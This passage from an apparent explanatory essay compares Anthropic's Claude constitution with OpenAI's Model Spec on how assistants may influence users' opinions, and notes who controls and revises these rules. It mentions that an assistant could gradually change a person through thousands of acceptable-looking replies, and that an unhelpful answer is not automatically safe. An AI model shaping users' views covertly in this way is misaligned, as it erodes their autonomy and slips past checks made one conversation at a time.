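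Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people. Nudging people towards an opinion in millions of conversations could affect society far more than one person nudging friends. Anthropic mentions the risks of people depending too much on AI and of their views becoming too similar. Claude can still disagree with users and tell them things they may not want to hear, so it could challenge Daniel about his daughter. Anthropic also says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, so its approach clearly differs from targets that favour doing nothing.

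Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of its defaults. They can have Claude argue one side of a controversial question for debate practice or take on a relationship persona in a companionship app. Daniel could therefore meet Claude as a companion, although it would still have to follow the rules on honesty and manipulation.

OpenAI has changed its position. The first version of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, came out in 2024 and included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", as *On OpenAI’s Model Spec* records. Read literally, that would discourage a chatbot from correcting a dangerous mistake. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of a later version, says instead that models should help users make their own best decisions. They should avoid "steering users with an agenda" but give critical feedback when appropriate.

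Both companies mainly restrict how their models may influence people. These restrictions are closer to norms for a role than to any of Carroll's eight targets. They are also easier to check in a single conversation than over several years, because an assistant could change someone gradually through thousands of replies that each look acceptable.

The companies also keep control of the rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a document the company revises as it learns from public feedback and from how people use its models. In late November 2026, the online version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* still described the document as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. It covers Anthropic's main, generally available models, but some specialised models don't fully fit it.

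Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document intends. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied took place in December 2025, a month before the document's date, so they aren't evidence of whether it changed Claude's behavior. Repeating the study on conversations from 2026 would be a start, but detecting gradual influence would require following the same users for much longer than a week.
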